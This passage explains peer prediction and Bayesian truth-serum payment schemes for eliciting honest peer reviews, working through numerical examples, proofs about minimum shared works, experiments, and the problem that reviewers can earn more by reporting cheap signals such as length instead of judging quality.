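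The mechanism rewards agreement on the same essay and penalizes agreement across different essays. Ann gains a point if she and Ben give the same verdict on an essay they both reviewed, and loses a point if her verdict on one essay matches Ben's verdict on a different one.

| Behaviour | Chance of agreeing on the same essay | Chance of agreeing across different essays | Ann's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
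| Both are honest | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Ann reverses every verdict, Ben is honest | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Ann always reports "good", Ben is honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always report "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both reverse every verdict | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Reporting "good" every time no longer pays. If all reviewers reverse every verdict, they earn as much as they would by being honest, but they have to do just as much reading, so they have little reason to try it. The organiser also no longer needs to know any signal probabilities. The method works as long as the essays come from the same general pool and honest reviewers agree more often than they would by chance.

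This payment also gives some information about expertise. Suppose Ann's signal is right 90% of the time and Ben's is still right only 70%. They now agree on the same essay with probability 0.66, and Ann's average payment doubles to 0.16. An organiser can therefore use mediocre reviewers to identify a good one, as long as essay quality is the only thing that makes their reports agree.

### Paying for mutual information

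A more general approach is to pay Ann according to how much Ann's reports reveal about Ben's. Kong and Schoenebeck worked out in 2019 which measures of this are safe to use. As Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, a measure needs two properties:

- It is zero when the two sets of reports are unrelated.
- It never rises when a reviewer garbles their signals, for example by reversing them, exaggerating them or replacing some of them with coin flips.

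Any measure with both properties is a mutual information. Every way of misreporting an essay is a form of garbling, so Ann can't do better than reporting honestly. This holds even if Ben is dishonest, as long as he applies the same rule to each essay separately.

These measures depend on the long-run frequency of each combination of reports, but the organiser sees only a few essays. To keep the guarantee, the payment must be unbiased, meaning that it equals the measure on average. The best-known measure, Shannon's mutual information, has no unbiased estimate from any fixed number of essays.

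In 2020, Kong found a measure that does have one, called determinant mutual information. To calculate it, start with the probability of each combination of honest reports on the essay:

| | Ben reports "good" | Ben reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports "good" | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Ann reports "bad" | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The determinant of the table is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the other two, or 0.29 × 0.29 − 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.04. The measure is the square of this, 0.0016. If Ann always reports "good", the bottom row contains only zeros, so the determinant is zero. If Ann reports "good" for half of the essays that look bad to her, the determinant falls to 0.02 and its square to 0.0004.

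With yes-or-no reports, the 2013 payment averages exactly twice the determinant, which is where the 0.08 came from. If honest reviewers tend to disagree, the determinant is negative and Ann could earn more by reversing every verdict. Squaring the determinant removes this incentive.

To estimate the square, the organiser needs four essays that Ann and Ben have both reviewed, and splits them into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if Ann and Ben each call one essay good and the other bad, and agree on which is good. It scores −1 if they each call one good and the other bad but disagree on which is good, and 0 in all other cases. Ann's payment is the product of the two scores.

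This payment is extremely noisy. With the essay's probabilities, two honest reviewers get 1 point about 3.6% of the time, −1 about 3.0% of the time, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.0064. To repay Ann for four readings at $20 each, the organiser would have to offer $12,500 per point, and Ann would have a 3% chance of owing that amount. Under the 2013 payment, $250 per point is enough to repay one reading.

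Aznag and colleagues show how to reduce the noise by averaging over every way of pairing the essays. This average has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the measure from the same fixed number of essays.

### How many works two reviewers must share

Aznag and colleagues also proved that reviewers must share at least four essays. If the organiser fixes the number at three or fewer, the only payment rule that satisfies both properties pays zero on average whatever the reviewers do. With yes-or-no reports and four or five essays, the squared determinant, or a constant multiple of it, is the only measure that satisfies both properties. At six essays there are others, including one that pays slightly more when a reviewer gives one answer more often than the other.

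The minimum is easiest to explain for yes-or-no reports, where three essays are not enough. The probability of any set of reports on three essays is the product of three cells from the table, so the average payment is a sum of terms that each multiply at most three cells. This sum has to be zero whenever the determinant is zero, so the determinant must be a factor of it. The average payment also can't be negative, because Ann can always guarantee zero by reporting at random. The determinant can be negative, so it must be a factor at least twice. Each term of the determinant multiplies two cells, so each term of its square multiplies four, which is more than three essays allow.

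The 2013 payment avoids this limit by assuming that honest reviewers agree more often than they would by chance. This assumption seems safe for most reviewing, and it makes the payment simpler and much less noisy. Aznag and colleagues describe another way to avoid the limit, by letting the number of essays vary. One of their measures needs fewer than three essays on average, though sometimes many more.

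Longer rating scales require reviewers to share more works. Kong proved that when both reviewers choose from n possible answers, they must share at least 2n works. Two reviewers who use a five-point scale therefore need ten papers in common, so a conference would have to assign papers in blocks. If Ann uses a five-point scale and Ben only answers yes or no, no fixed number of shared papers is enough, and Ann's average payment must be zero.

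With three or more possible answers, the determinant can also be zero even when the reports are related. Suppose Ann sorts papers into "accept", "borderline" and "reject", and the distribution of Ben's verdicts on the borderline papers is exactly halfway between the distributions for the accepted and rejected ones. The determinant is then zero, and both reviewers earn nothing on average for their honest work.

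The guarantees for mutual information also assume that reviewers treat each work separately. Real reviewers often see a whole batch first and may not want to reject all of it. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, proved that honesty is still Ann's best choice under the determinant payment when she can look at every signal before reporting, as long as Ben treats each work separately.

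If neither of them does, an uninformative equilibrium can return. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to report "good, bad, good, bad" on every batch of four. Each gets 1 every time without reading anything. In Frongillo's example, honest reviewers average only 1/4 even though they always receive identical signals. The organiser can prevent patterns based on position by shuffling the papers separately for each reviewer, but reviewers could still base a pattern on something like the first letter of the title.

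### Rankings instead of verdicts

Reviewers usually have a more detailed opinion of a paper than "good" or "bad". Frongillo notes that the determinant payment generally stops rewarding honesty when reviewers have to report finely graded opinions using only a few categories. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking for rankings.

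The payment depends on how two reviewers, Ann and Ben, order each pair of papers. Each gets a point for every pair they put in the same order and loses a point for every pair they don't. For example, if Ann ranks three papers A, B, C and Ben ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each gets 1 point. When reviewers have read different sets of papers, the organiser compares each reviewer with one randomly chosen colleague on the pairs both have read.

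This scheme pays a plain bonus for agreeing, which failed for the disappointed buyer. It works better here because neither order of two papers is more common in advance. Chen and colleagues assume that reviewers have no reason to favour any paper before reading, and that each reviewer is more likely to perceive two papers in their true order than in reverse. A colleague is therefore more likely to agree than disagree with Ann's honest ranking of a pair, however detailed her opinion is. Honesty also gives Ann the best chance of reaching any particular score, so it suits reviewers who care about a prize or a cutoff as well as those who care about their average score.

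Reviewers could still get full marks by all ranking the papers in numerical order. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest showing each reviewer the papers under different random labels. If reviewers can't coordinate another way, honest ranking then scores at least as well as any other joint strategy, and the only one that can match it is for everyone to completely reverse their rankings. They acknowledge that the scheme would work less well if reviewers could rank papers by something like the authors' institutions.

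In simulations by Chen and colleagues, honest rankings earned more than random ones, as the theory predicts. The researchers also tried the payment on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where their assumptions might not hold. The real rankings again tended to earn more than random ones, though not at every score. The more swaps the researchers made in one person's ranking, the less that person earned on average. This suggests that the payment can distinguish careful rankings from careless ones. The people who ranked the sushi were not being paid this way, so the results don't show how people respond to the payment.

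### An experiment with paid reviewers

Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, tested how people respond. They recruited 150 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to review three short texts. Two were extracts from poems with added spelling mistakes, and the third was mostly random words. Reviewers rated each text from 0 to 2 on its grammar, its clarity and whether it could belong to a love poem. Five professors and tutors of English rated the same texts, and the researchers used their median ratings as the correct answers.

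Everyone received 20 cents. One group of 50 could also earn up to 10 cents for agreeing with other members of the group. Another 50 were offered the same bonus and read a note explaining that researchers had proved honesty to be the best strategy. Carvalho and colleagues show that rewarding simple agreement, as this bonus did, is enough to encourage honesty if reviewers initially consider every rating equally likely.

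| Group | Average total error over nine ratings | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4.56 | 196 |
| Bonus | 3.94 | 179 |
| Bonus and explanation | 3.40 | 216 |

The group with the bonus and the explanation was clearly more accurate than the group with neither. The effect of the bonus alone is less certain, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The bonus alone also didn't lead people to spend longer on the task. The note explaining the payment also told people to consider each question thoroughly, which might have improved their answers without any bonus. No group received the note alone, so we can't tell whether it did.

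The experiment has a more encouraging result for an organiser who wants to select reviewers. Carvalho and colleagues calculated the bonuses that people who were not offered one would have earned for agreeing with others. The correlation between these bonuses and the size of people's errors was −0.72, so the people who agreed most with others were usually the most accurate. However, the task was easy enough that the average rating was only about half a point from the correct answer. Agreement is a much less reliable guide to accuracy when most reviewers miss the same flaw.

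### A design for conferences

*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) proposes paying conference reviewers by peer prediction. Authors bid for a limited number of review slots in an artificial currency, which they earn by reviewing. The highest bidders get the slots and all pay the highest losing bid. If the conference paid a flat fee per review, people could earn the currency with careless reviews, and bids would rise.

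In this scheme, at least three people review each paper and score it on several criteria, starting with those that take the least effort to judge. One possible order is the clarity of the writing, how easily others could reproduce the results, technical correctness, the value of the contribution, and overall quality. The reviewers then forecast one another's scores. For each criterion, Ann forecasts Ben's score, sees the score of a third reviewer, Cara, and revises the forecast.

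Ann earns more if both forecasts are accurate. She also earns more if seeing Ben's score makes it easier for Cara to forecast Ann's. If Ann made up her score, Ben's score would contain no information about it, so seeing it would not help Cara. The organiser can pay more for the harder criteria, so that reviewers who judge only the writing earn less than those who check the results.

If nobody makes any effort, reviewers' average payment is at most zero. Srinivasan and Morgenstern prove that with suitable weights, careful and honest reviewing is an equilibrium in which the payment more than makes up for the effort. To set the weights, the organiser has to know roughly how much effort each criterion takes.

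The scheme also requires a lot of work from reviewers. With five criteria, each reviewer must give five scores and ten forecasts for every paper, and each forecast is a list of probabilities for the possible scores. Lehmann's worry about complexity applies to this scheme. Srinivasan and Morgenstern present their design as a theoretical foundation and say that many questions remain before a conference could use it.

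### Scoring written reviews

All these schemes compare scores, verdicts or rankings, but much of the value of a review is in its text. Nobody can list the probability of every review Ben might write. A language model could supply these probabilities, since it can assign one to any piece of text.

An organiser could use the model to estimate the probability of Ben's review given only the paper's abstract, and then given both the abstract and Ann's review. The organiser would pay Ann the increase in the logarithm of that probability. This payment equals the one from the 2005 method with the logarithmic rule, minus an amount that Ann can't affect.

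As an invented example, suppose Ann and Ben both point out that an experiment has no control group. The model might give Ben's comment a probability of 1 in 1,000 from the abstract alone and 1 in 50 once it also has Ann's review. Ann would earn the natural logarithm of this 20-fold increase, or about 3 points. Copying the abstract into the review, one of the tricks that impressed evaluators in the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, would earn almost nothing because the model already has the abstract.

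The original method's conditions still apply. Honesty is Ann's best strategy only if the model's forecasts are close to what she would believe about Ben's review. If certain phrases change the forecasts too much, reviewers have a reason to use them.

In a new version of the uninformative equilibrium, Ann and Ben both ask the same language model to write their reviews. Their reviews would then have a lot in common even if neither had read the paper. The organiser could also generate a review with a language model and include it with the abstract in both forecasts, so that Ann earns little for anything a model would have written. This works only if the organiser's model writes reviews similar to the ones Ann and Ben submit.

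## Truth serums: asking reviewers what other reviewers will say

The 2005 peer prediction method requires the organiser to know in advance how likely each verdict is for good and bad work. An organiser who doesn't know this can ask the reviewers. Under Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, each reviewer gives a verdict and forecasts what share of the other reviewers will give each verdict.

The verdict earns an information score:

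log(actual share of reviewers who gave this verdict ÷ average forecast of that share)

The logarithm is the natural one. The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies n forecasts together and takes the nth root. The forecast earns a separate forecast score, which adds up the following quantity over all the possible verdicts:

actual share × log(forecast share ÷ actual share)

A perfect forecast scores zero and any other forecast scores less.

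Suppose 30% of a large panel call a paper flawed and 70% call it sound, when every reviewer had forecast 15% and 85%. "Flawed" is twice as common as forecast, so it scores log 2, or about 0.69. "Sound" scores log(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. Everyone also loses 0.07 for the inaccurate forecast. The minority scores higher than the majority, which could not happen under a plain bonus for agreement. Gains and losses cancel across the panel, so an organiser must add a fixed fee to pay the average reviewer anything.

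### Why an honest verdict should beat its forecast

A reviewer who finds a flaw will expect more colleagues to say "flawed" than a reviewer who found nothing would, because a flaw that one reader noticed is probably visible to others. The average forecast of how many will say "flawed" includes forecasts from reviewers who found nothing, so the reviewer who found the flaw should expect that average to be too low, even if they expect to be in the minority.

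The disappointed buyer from the previous section shows the effect. A disappointed buyer forecasts that 46% of the others will be disappointed, and a pleased buyer forecasts 29%. If a large number of buyers report honestly, the information scores are:

| | Share disappointed | Average forecast of that share | Score for "disappointed" | Score for "pleased" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good product | 15% | 31% | −0.73 | 0.22 |
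| Bad product | 55% | 37% | 0.38 | −0.30 |

The disappointed buyer thinks there is a 79% chance that the product is bad, and so expects to earn 0.15 by being honest and to lose 0.19 by claiming to be pleased. A bonus for agreement, by contrast, gave the same buyer a reason to lie. The organiser doesn't need to know any of the percentages the buyers used.

But the argument requires the buyers to share a common prior. Lehmann points out that an organiser could check this from the answers, that no study has reported doing so, and that public datasets often show people starting from very different beliefs. The argument also fails for reviewers who know their tastes are unusual. If a reviewer dislikes a popular method and knows few others do, that dislike is no reason to expect more colleagues to call the paper flawed.

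The group must also be large. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people that translates easily to reviewing. A paper has a 70% chance of being good. Each reviewer gets a favourable signal 80% of the time if the paper is good and 10% of the time if it is bad. A reviewer with a favourable signal expects to lose 0.45 points by reporting it and to gain 0.30 by reporting the opposite, even if the other two are honest.

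The rule compares a forecast with a share calculated from a single remaining report. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, it counts that share as either one third or two thirds. A reviewer with a favourable signal forecasts that 76% of reports will be favourable, which is higher than the share can ever be. "Favourable" therefore always looks less common than forecast, and "unfavourable" more common. Most papers get about three reviews, so the original serum is unsuitable for ordinary peer review.

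### A version for three reviewers

Witkowski and Parkes designed a robust version that works with three or more people. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara review the essay from earlier sections, and each gives a verdict and a forecast. To score Ann's verdict, the organiser takes Ben's forecast and moves it up if Ann reported "good" or down if she reported "bad". The size of the move is the smaller of Ben's forecast and 1 minus Ben's forecast, so the result stays between 0 and 1. Ann's total score is the quadratic score of this adjusted forecast plus the quadratic score of her own forecast, both measured against Cara's verdict.

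Suppose Ann's signal is favourable. Ben forecasts 0.58 if his signal was also favourable and 0.42 if it wasn't.

| Ben's forecast | Adjusted forecast if Ann reports "good" | Adjusted forecast if Ann reports "bad" | Ann's belief about Cara if she knew Ben's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.42 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.50 |

In both rows, Ann's honest report brings the adjusted forecast closer to what she would believe, so the quadratic rule gives her more points for it. Ann expects 0.64 points for an honest verdict and 0.52 for a false one. The method needs the quadratic rule because the logarithmic rule does not always favour the closer forecast. The adjustment works for any shared starting beliefs because Ben's forecast uses only his own signal, so adding a favourable signal from Ann should always raise it and adding an unfavourable one should always lower it.

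The incentive to read is also stronger here than under the 2005 method. Reading the essay adds about 0.063 points to Ann's expected total, so if she values the time that takes at $20, the organiser must offer about $320 per point instead of more than $1,560. A reviewer who reads nothing would still average about $425 at that rate, because the scores are never negative.

There is still an uninformative equilibrium, in which all three reviewers call every essay good and forecast that everyone else will too. They each earn 2 points, the maximum, while honest reviewers average 1.39. With at least four reviewers, Witkowski and Parkes can keep the total budget constant by leaving out one reviewer at random, scoring the rest, and giving the one left out whatever remains. Reviewers then can't earn more on average by colluding, though they can still avoid reading the essays.

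The robust Bayesian truth serum accepts only yes-or-no verdicts. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends it to questions with more than two possible answers while keeping it usable in small groups.

### PeerBTS: a lottery for good reviewers

Conferences rarely pay reviewers, but they can reward them with places on the programme. Lyon and colleagues use this in PeerBTS, where members of a group review each other's proposals and predict the share of reviewers who will approve each one. An ordinary impartial rule fills most places. A lottery among the reviewers fills the rest, and reviewers with higher scores under the robust serum have a better chance of winning.

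PeerBTS allows one person to win both for their proposal and for their reviewing. This sometimes leaves a place empty, but it removes an incentive to lie that would arise if the reserved places went to the best-scoring reviewers who had not already won. Suppose that rule applied, with one place for the best proposal and one for the best reviewer. Ann's proposal ranks first and Ben's second, while Ben is the best reviewer and Cara the second best, so Ann and Ben get the two places. If Cara can push Ben's proposal above Ann's, Ben takes the proposal place and Cara gets the reviewer place.

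Lyon and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a reviewer whose peers approve 20% of proposals and make random forecasts. The reviewer earns 0.68 on average for honest verdicts and 0.5 for coin flips. But the calculation assumes that the "honest" reviewer approves 20% of proposals independently of which ones the others approve. Under the same assumption, a reviewer who disapproves of everything would earn 0.8. The calculation also overstates how far the random forecasts move. With the correct adjustment, constant disapproval still earns more than honesty, 0.73 against 0.67.

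This is consistent with the proof that honesty is an equilibrium, since that proof assumes that the other reviewers forecast sensibly and that their verdicts are related. It shows what can happen when those assumptions fail. Lyon and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives are "fundamentally incentives to follow the pack", but argue that these still give reviewers a reason to put in some effort. That argument seems weak for a conference that rejects most submissions, because reviewers there can follow the pack by rejecting everything.

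In simulations by Lyon and colleagues, better forecasters consistently had better chances in the lottery, but the advantage was small. Even with settings chosen to produce a large difference, accurate forecasters had only about 20% more to gain than poor ones. The selected group contained fewer of the truly best proposals as the lottery's share of places grew. Lyon and colleagues recommend reserving only a few places for the lottery, and note that a single one is enough to create the incentive. They did not simulate reviewers who try to manipulate the system.

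They also report a pilot at a workshop with 60 reviewers and 53 submissions. While bidding for papers to review, each reviewer briefly looked at six randomly assigned submissions and predicted their final average scores on a five-point scale. The predictions were off by 0.69 points on average, and 89.5% of reviewers had an average error below 1 point.

Lyon and colleagues call this fairly accurate, but that is hard to judge without knowing how much the final scores varied. If most papers ended up between 3 and 4, a reviewer who predicted 3.5 every time would rarely be off by more than half a point. The differences between reviewers are more encouraging. Their average errors had a standard deviation of 0.43, whereas luck over six papers would probably produce only about 0.2 if all reviewers were equally skilled. Some of the remaining variation may come from reviewers using the scale differently.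 The pilot tested whether reviewers can forecast scores, but it didn't include a lottery, so it couldn't show whether one would make them read more carefully.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

The serum rewards answers that are more common than the reviewers predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found that these answers are also more likely to be correct. They propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer over the one with the most votes. In the earlier example, this would mean treating the paper as flawed, even though 70% of the panel called it sound.

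Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In a simple model of the question, 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% say yes when it isn't. People know these percentages but aren't sure which situation they are in, so their forecasts of the share saying yes fall in between. Those who say yes forecast 86%, and those who say no forecast 71%. The actual 67% is lower than both forecasts, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

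Asking people how confident they are would not solve the problem, because respondents who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues also constructed a second question with the same votes and confidence levels but the opposite correct answer. Any method that uses only votes and confidence must get one of the questions wrong.

They tested their method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to an even split, so the method rarely overturned the majority.

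The art questions look most like reviewing. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a work worth $100,000 was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. A panel of reviewers who know that a journal rejects most submissions could fail to recognise an excellent paper for the same reason.

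Three reviewers are too few for the method to work well. Suppose reviewers forecast that 15% of their colleagues will call a paper flawed, but only 10% of all qualified reviewers would. "Flawed" is then less popular than forecast. But in a group of three, there is a 27% chance that at least one reviewer calls the paper flawed, and one vote in three is well above 15%. An editor who followed the method would side with that reviewer every time.

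Larger panels reduce this kind of error, but the method still depends on people having good information and a reasonable idea of what others think. Kong and Schoenebeck mention work by Riley that found a similar rule beats majority voting in some cases and does worse in others.

### Finding experts without a track record

The Philadelphia model also suggests a way to find experts. People who correctly said no forecast that 71% of people would say yes, which was closer to the actual 67% than the 86% forecast by people who said yes. Someone who knows both the right answer and the common mistake can predict how many people will make that mistake. Prelec and colleagues proved that, in their model, these forecasts can identify the people who give the highest probability to the correct answer.

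An editor could ask a new reviewer to forecast the other reviewers' verdicts, then score those forecasts as soon as the other reviews arrive. A reviewer who calls a paper flawed but correctly forecasts that most others will call it sound may have seen something the others missed.

A reviewer can forecast colleagues well without being an expert. One who knows that a journal's reviewers recommend rejection 80% of the time can forecast 80% for every paper without reading any of them. The editor could correct for this with a skill score measured against that forecast, though skill scores are generally improper. It is harder to deal with a crank who rejects every paper that uses a certain method. If the crank knows that nobody else does this, the crank's forecasts may be excellent, and the editor would need to read the reasons in the review to tell the crank from an expert.

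### Neighbours who ranked entrepreneurs

The robust serum has had a large field test in which people had strong reasons to lie. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, put 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India, into groups of about five neighbours. Members ranked themselves and each other on profits, household income and assets, and on how much a $100 grant would raise each person's monthly profits. The researchers then gave grants to a random third of the owners and measured the results.

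The neighbours could help predict who would profit most from a grant. The average grant raised monthly profits by 9.4% of its value, while grants to people whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third raised profits by an estimated 24% to 30%. The rankings were still informative after the researchers accounted for a wide range of personal and business characteristics. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error that did not change the conclusions.

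The researchers told half of the participants that their rankings would help decide who got grants. In the 2020 draft of the paper, Hussam and colleagues report that this reduced the correlation between the rankings and the truth by 30% to 34%, because people favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. The researchers also paid some groups under the robust serum. The serum requires yes-or-no answers, so they treated each ranking as 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain person was the best in the group.

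The payments made people's rankings of their neighbours substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism toward family and friends. They did little to improve people's rankings of themselves. Rigol, Hussam and Roth (2017) put the improvement more strongly in an earlier draft, *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, stating that payments doubled the predictive power of rankings of others.

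To save money, the researchers used the serum's payments only for the rankings of profits, income and assets. They did not pay for the rankings of who would gain most from a grant, and they told no one that these rankings would affect who received one. The experiment's most striking result, the returns of 24% to 30%, therefore shows what neighbours know when they have little reason to lie. The evidence for the serum comes from the paid rankings, which the researchers checked against the entrepreneurs' own survey answers and a count of their possessions.

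### Do people understand the payment or just trust it?

Many of the entrepreneurs would have struggled to follow the payment rule, so the surveyors did not explain it and just told participants that they could do no better than to tell the truth. In a companion experiment, *Paying for the Truth*, Roth and Rigol (2016) found evidence that honest answers did maximise people's expected payments, given what they believed about others. This assurance improved accuracy about as much as a simple, fully explained payment for being right.

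Lehmann calls this approach the intimidation method, and argues that most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum actually test it. An organiser could make the same promise but pay everyone at random. The promise seems to work. In one of several experiments by Weaver and Prelec that Lehmann reviews, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. When the researchers told another group that honesty would maximise their payments, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%.

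Other results are weaker. Barrage and Lee asked students to vote on donating to a public good. The donation won 40% of the vote when it was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical but students were told that honesty would be rewarded. Warning students about the tendency to exaggerate worked just as well. Baillon and colleagues found that promising a reward for honesty made no difference to people's answers about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages.

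In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid people according to their serum scores without telling them that honest answers would score better. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and saw their scores after each answer. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names. This suggests that people can learn from the scores themselves, at least over a long series of quick questions. A reviewer who handles six papers a year would learn much more slowly.

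People can also learn to cheat with experience. In a repeated game that Gao and colleagues designed to test ordinary peer prediction, players could see what each combination of reports would pay. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less honest than players who received a flat fee. Honest reporting took no effort and collusion was easy, so the game was an unusually hard test for peer prediction. Still, an organiser can't assume that reviewers who understand a payment rule better will be more honest.

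In 2025, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested a simpler scheme called peer betting, in which people bet on how others will answer. They explained the payments in full and did not hint that honesty was the best strategy. Participants had to work out which of two boxes was the right one, and could do a tedious task to draw a marble from that box as a clue. Those paid by peer betting did more of these tasks than those paid a flat fee, but fewer than those paid for being right. People who put in more effort were also more accurate. In a second study, peer betting made people feel that they understood less. A separate 2025 experiment with a very similar scheme found no effect on honesty.

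Academic reviewers are likely to look up the payment rule and discover that the promise holds only if the other reviewers are honest and everyone starts from similar beliefs. Lehmann warns that people who learn this may stop trusting the organiser's instructions.

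## When the expert sees what other reviewers miss

Suppose Ann reads a mathematics paper closely and finds a mistake in the proof that makes the main theorem false. The paper is clear and confident, and Ann expects Ben, the other reviewer, to miss the mistake. If the editor pays a bonus for agreement, Ann does better by recommending acceptance unless she thinks Ben will probably reject the paper.

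The 2013 payment, which subtracts agreement across different papers, has a different threshold. Suppose Ben rejects 60% of the papers he reviews, and Ann thinks he will reject this one with probability p. Rejecting it earns Ann p − 0.6 on average, and accepting it earns her (1 − p) − 0.4, or 0.6 − p. She therefore earns more by honestly rejecting the paper exactly when p is above 0.6, meaning she thinks Ben is more likely to reject this paper than an average one.

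An obvious flaw will usually pass this test, but a hard-to-spot mistake in a polished paper may not. If Ben rejects only 30% of papers that look this good, Ann expects to lose 0.3 points by reporting the mistake and to gain 0.3 by hiding it. The Bayesian truth serum can also lower her score, because "flawed" gets a negative information score whenever fewer reviewers say it than the panel predicted.

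### Cheap signals

Ann's problem comes from easily observed features, such as polish, that Ben can judge without checking the proof. In the essay example, reviewers agree most on the features that take the least effort to examine.

| What both reviewers report | Chance of agreeing on the same essay | Payment after subtracting chance agreement | Effort (low-cost reviewer / high-cost reviewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
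| Quality | 0.58 | 0.08 | 5 / 10 |
| Writing | 0.82 | 0.32 | 2 / 4 |
| Length | 1 | 0.50 | 1 / 1 |

Reviewers still earn nothing by calling every essay good. But if they all call long essays good and short ones bad, they earn more than six times as much as they would by reporting quality, for a fifth or a tenth of the effort. Under the determinant payment, which squares the differences, they earn 39 times as much. Judging by length is also an equilibrium, because a reviewer who alone switched to reporting quality would match the others only half the time and earn nothing.

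The organiser also cannot rely on reviewers who start out honest to stay honest. If Ben reports his quality signal, Ann earns 0.08 by reporting her own quality signal and 0.096 by reporting her writing signal. Truthful reporting is therefore no longer an equilibrium once reviewers can see the writing.

The reason is that the writing signal matches the essay's true quality 74% of the time, and the quality signal only 70%. Judging quality is still useful, because it shows how far to trust the writing. A reviewer who finds an essay well written should put the chance that it is good at 74%. Judging its quality as well would raise that to 87% if the judgment is favorable and lower it to 55% if not. Both are above 50%, so a reviewer who can only answer "good" or "bad" would say "good" in either case.

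### Why comparing reports can't solve this in general

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that cheap signals are a problem for a very wide class of payments. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Reviewers can observe several features of a work, and some features take less effort than others.
2. The organiser doesn't know how reviewers' signals are related, so the payment rule has to work whatever the relation is. Gao and colleagues call such a rule universal if it also works for any group of three or more.
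3. The payment depends only on what reviewers report.
4. Take any two features that reviewers could report honestly in equilibrium. One of them pays at least as well as the other. If that one happens to be the cheap signal and the other is quality, every reviewer is better off when they all report the cheap signal, because they also save the effort of judging quality.

The first premise is hard to dispute. In the simplest version of the model, the superficial signal takes no effort, looks identical to everyone and is unrelated to quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, allow it to be related to quality. They also discuss how a large class of students could settle on the same feature. The students probably couldn't all agree on one, but they might still arrive at similar grades if each combined several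 superficial features.

An organiser can more easily avoid the second premise. The 2005 method, for example, isn't universal, because it uses known signal probabilities. The conclusion is also only that every universal rule has at least one situation in which the low-effort signal pays best. If specialists agree closely about which proofs are sound but have very different tastes in prose, honest reviewing could pay best. The organiser can't tell from the reports alone which situation applies.

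### Checking some of the work

Gao and colleagues suggest having a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, judge some of the work. The organiser pays reviewers for agreeing with the evaluator on the checked works, without telling them in advance which works those are. For the rest, the organiser can pay either a flat fee or a peer prediction payment. Peer prediction can require more checks than a flat fee.

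Suppose length is the only signal that takes little effort to judge, judging quality takes an extra $20 of effort, and the organiser pays $400 per point. The evaluator always judges quality correctly. When the organiser checks an honest verdict, it earns 0.2 points, or $80, after chance agreement is subtracted. A verdict based on length earns nothing on average. If unchecked essays earn a flat fee, the organiser has to check 25% of essays to cover the $20 of effort.

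Suppose the organiser replaces the flat fee with the 2013 payment. On each unchecked essay, honest reviewers earn $32 and reviewers who all report length earn $200. The organiser must check about 76% of the essays before honest reviewing pays as well as reporting length.

Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, adding peer prediction does not reduce the number of checks needed for any universal mechanism they knew of, including the robust Bayesian truth serum. The flat fee also makes honesty a reviewer's best choice, whatever the others do. In an earlier project, they used checks and flat rewards to grade students' work in a large class over three years, and reported that the system worked well.

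The comparison does demand a lot of peer prediction, because it requires honesty to pay better than every other equilibrium. In the example, if reviewers already expect each other to be honest, the 2013 payment covers their effort without any checks ($32 against $20). In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that at least three ways of comparing peer prediction with spot checks had given different and even contradictory results. They propose a common measure that expresses how effective peer prediction is in terms of spot checks.

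Checks work only if a reviewer who expects to be checked would rather judge quality than report a signal that takes little effort to observe. With yes-or-no verdicts, this condition fails for the essay because its writing matches true quality more often than the quality signal does. The organiser can fix this by asking for a probability and paying the reviewer its quadratic score against the evaluator's verdict. Judging quality as well as writing then earns the reviewer about 0.025 more points per checked essay.

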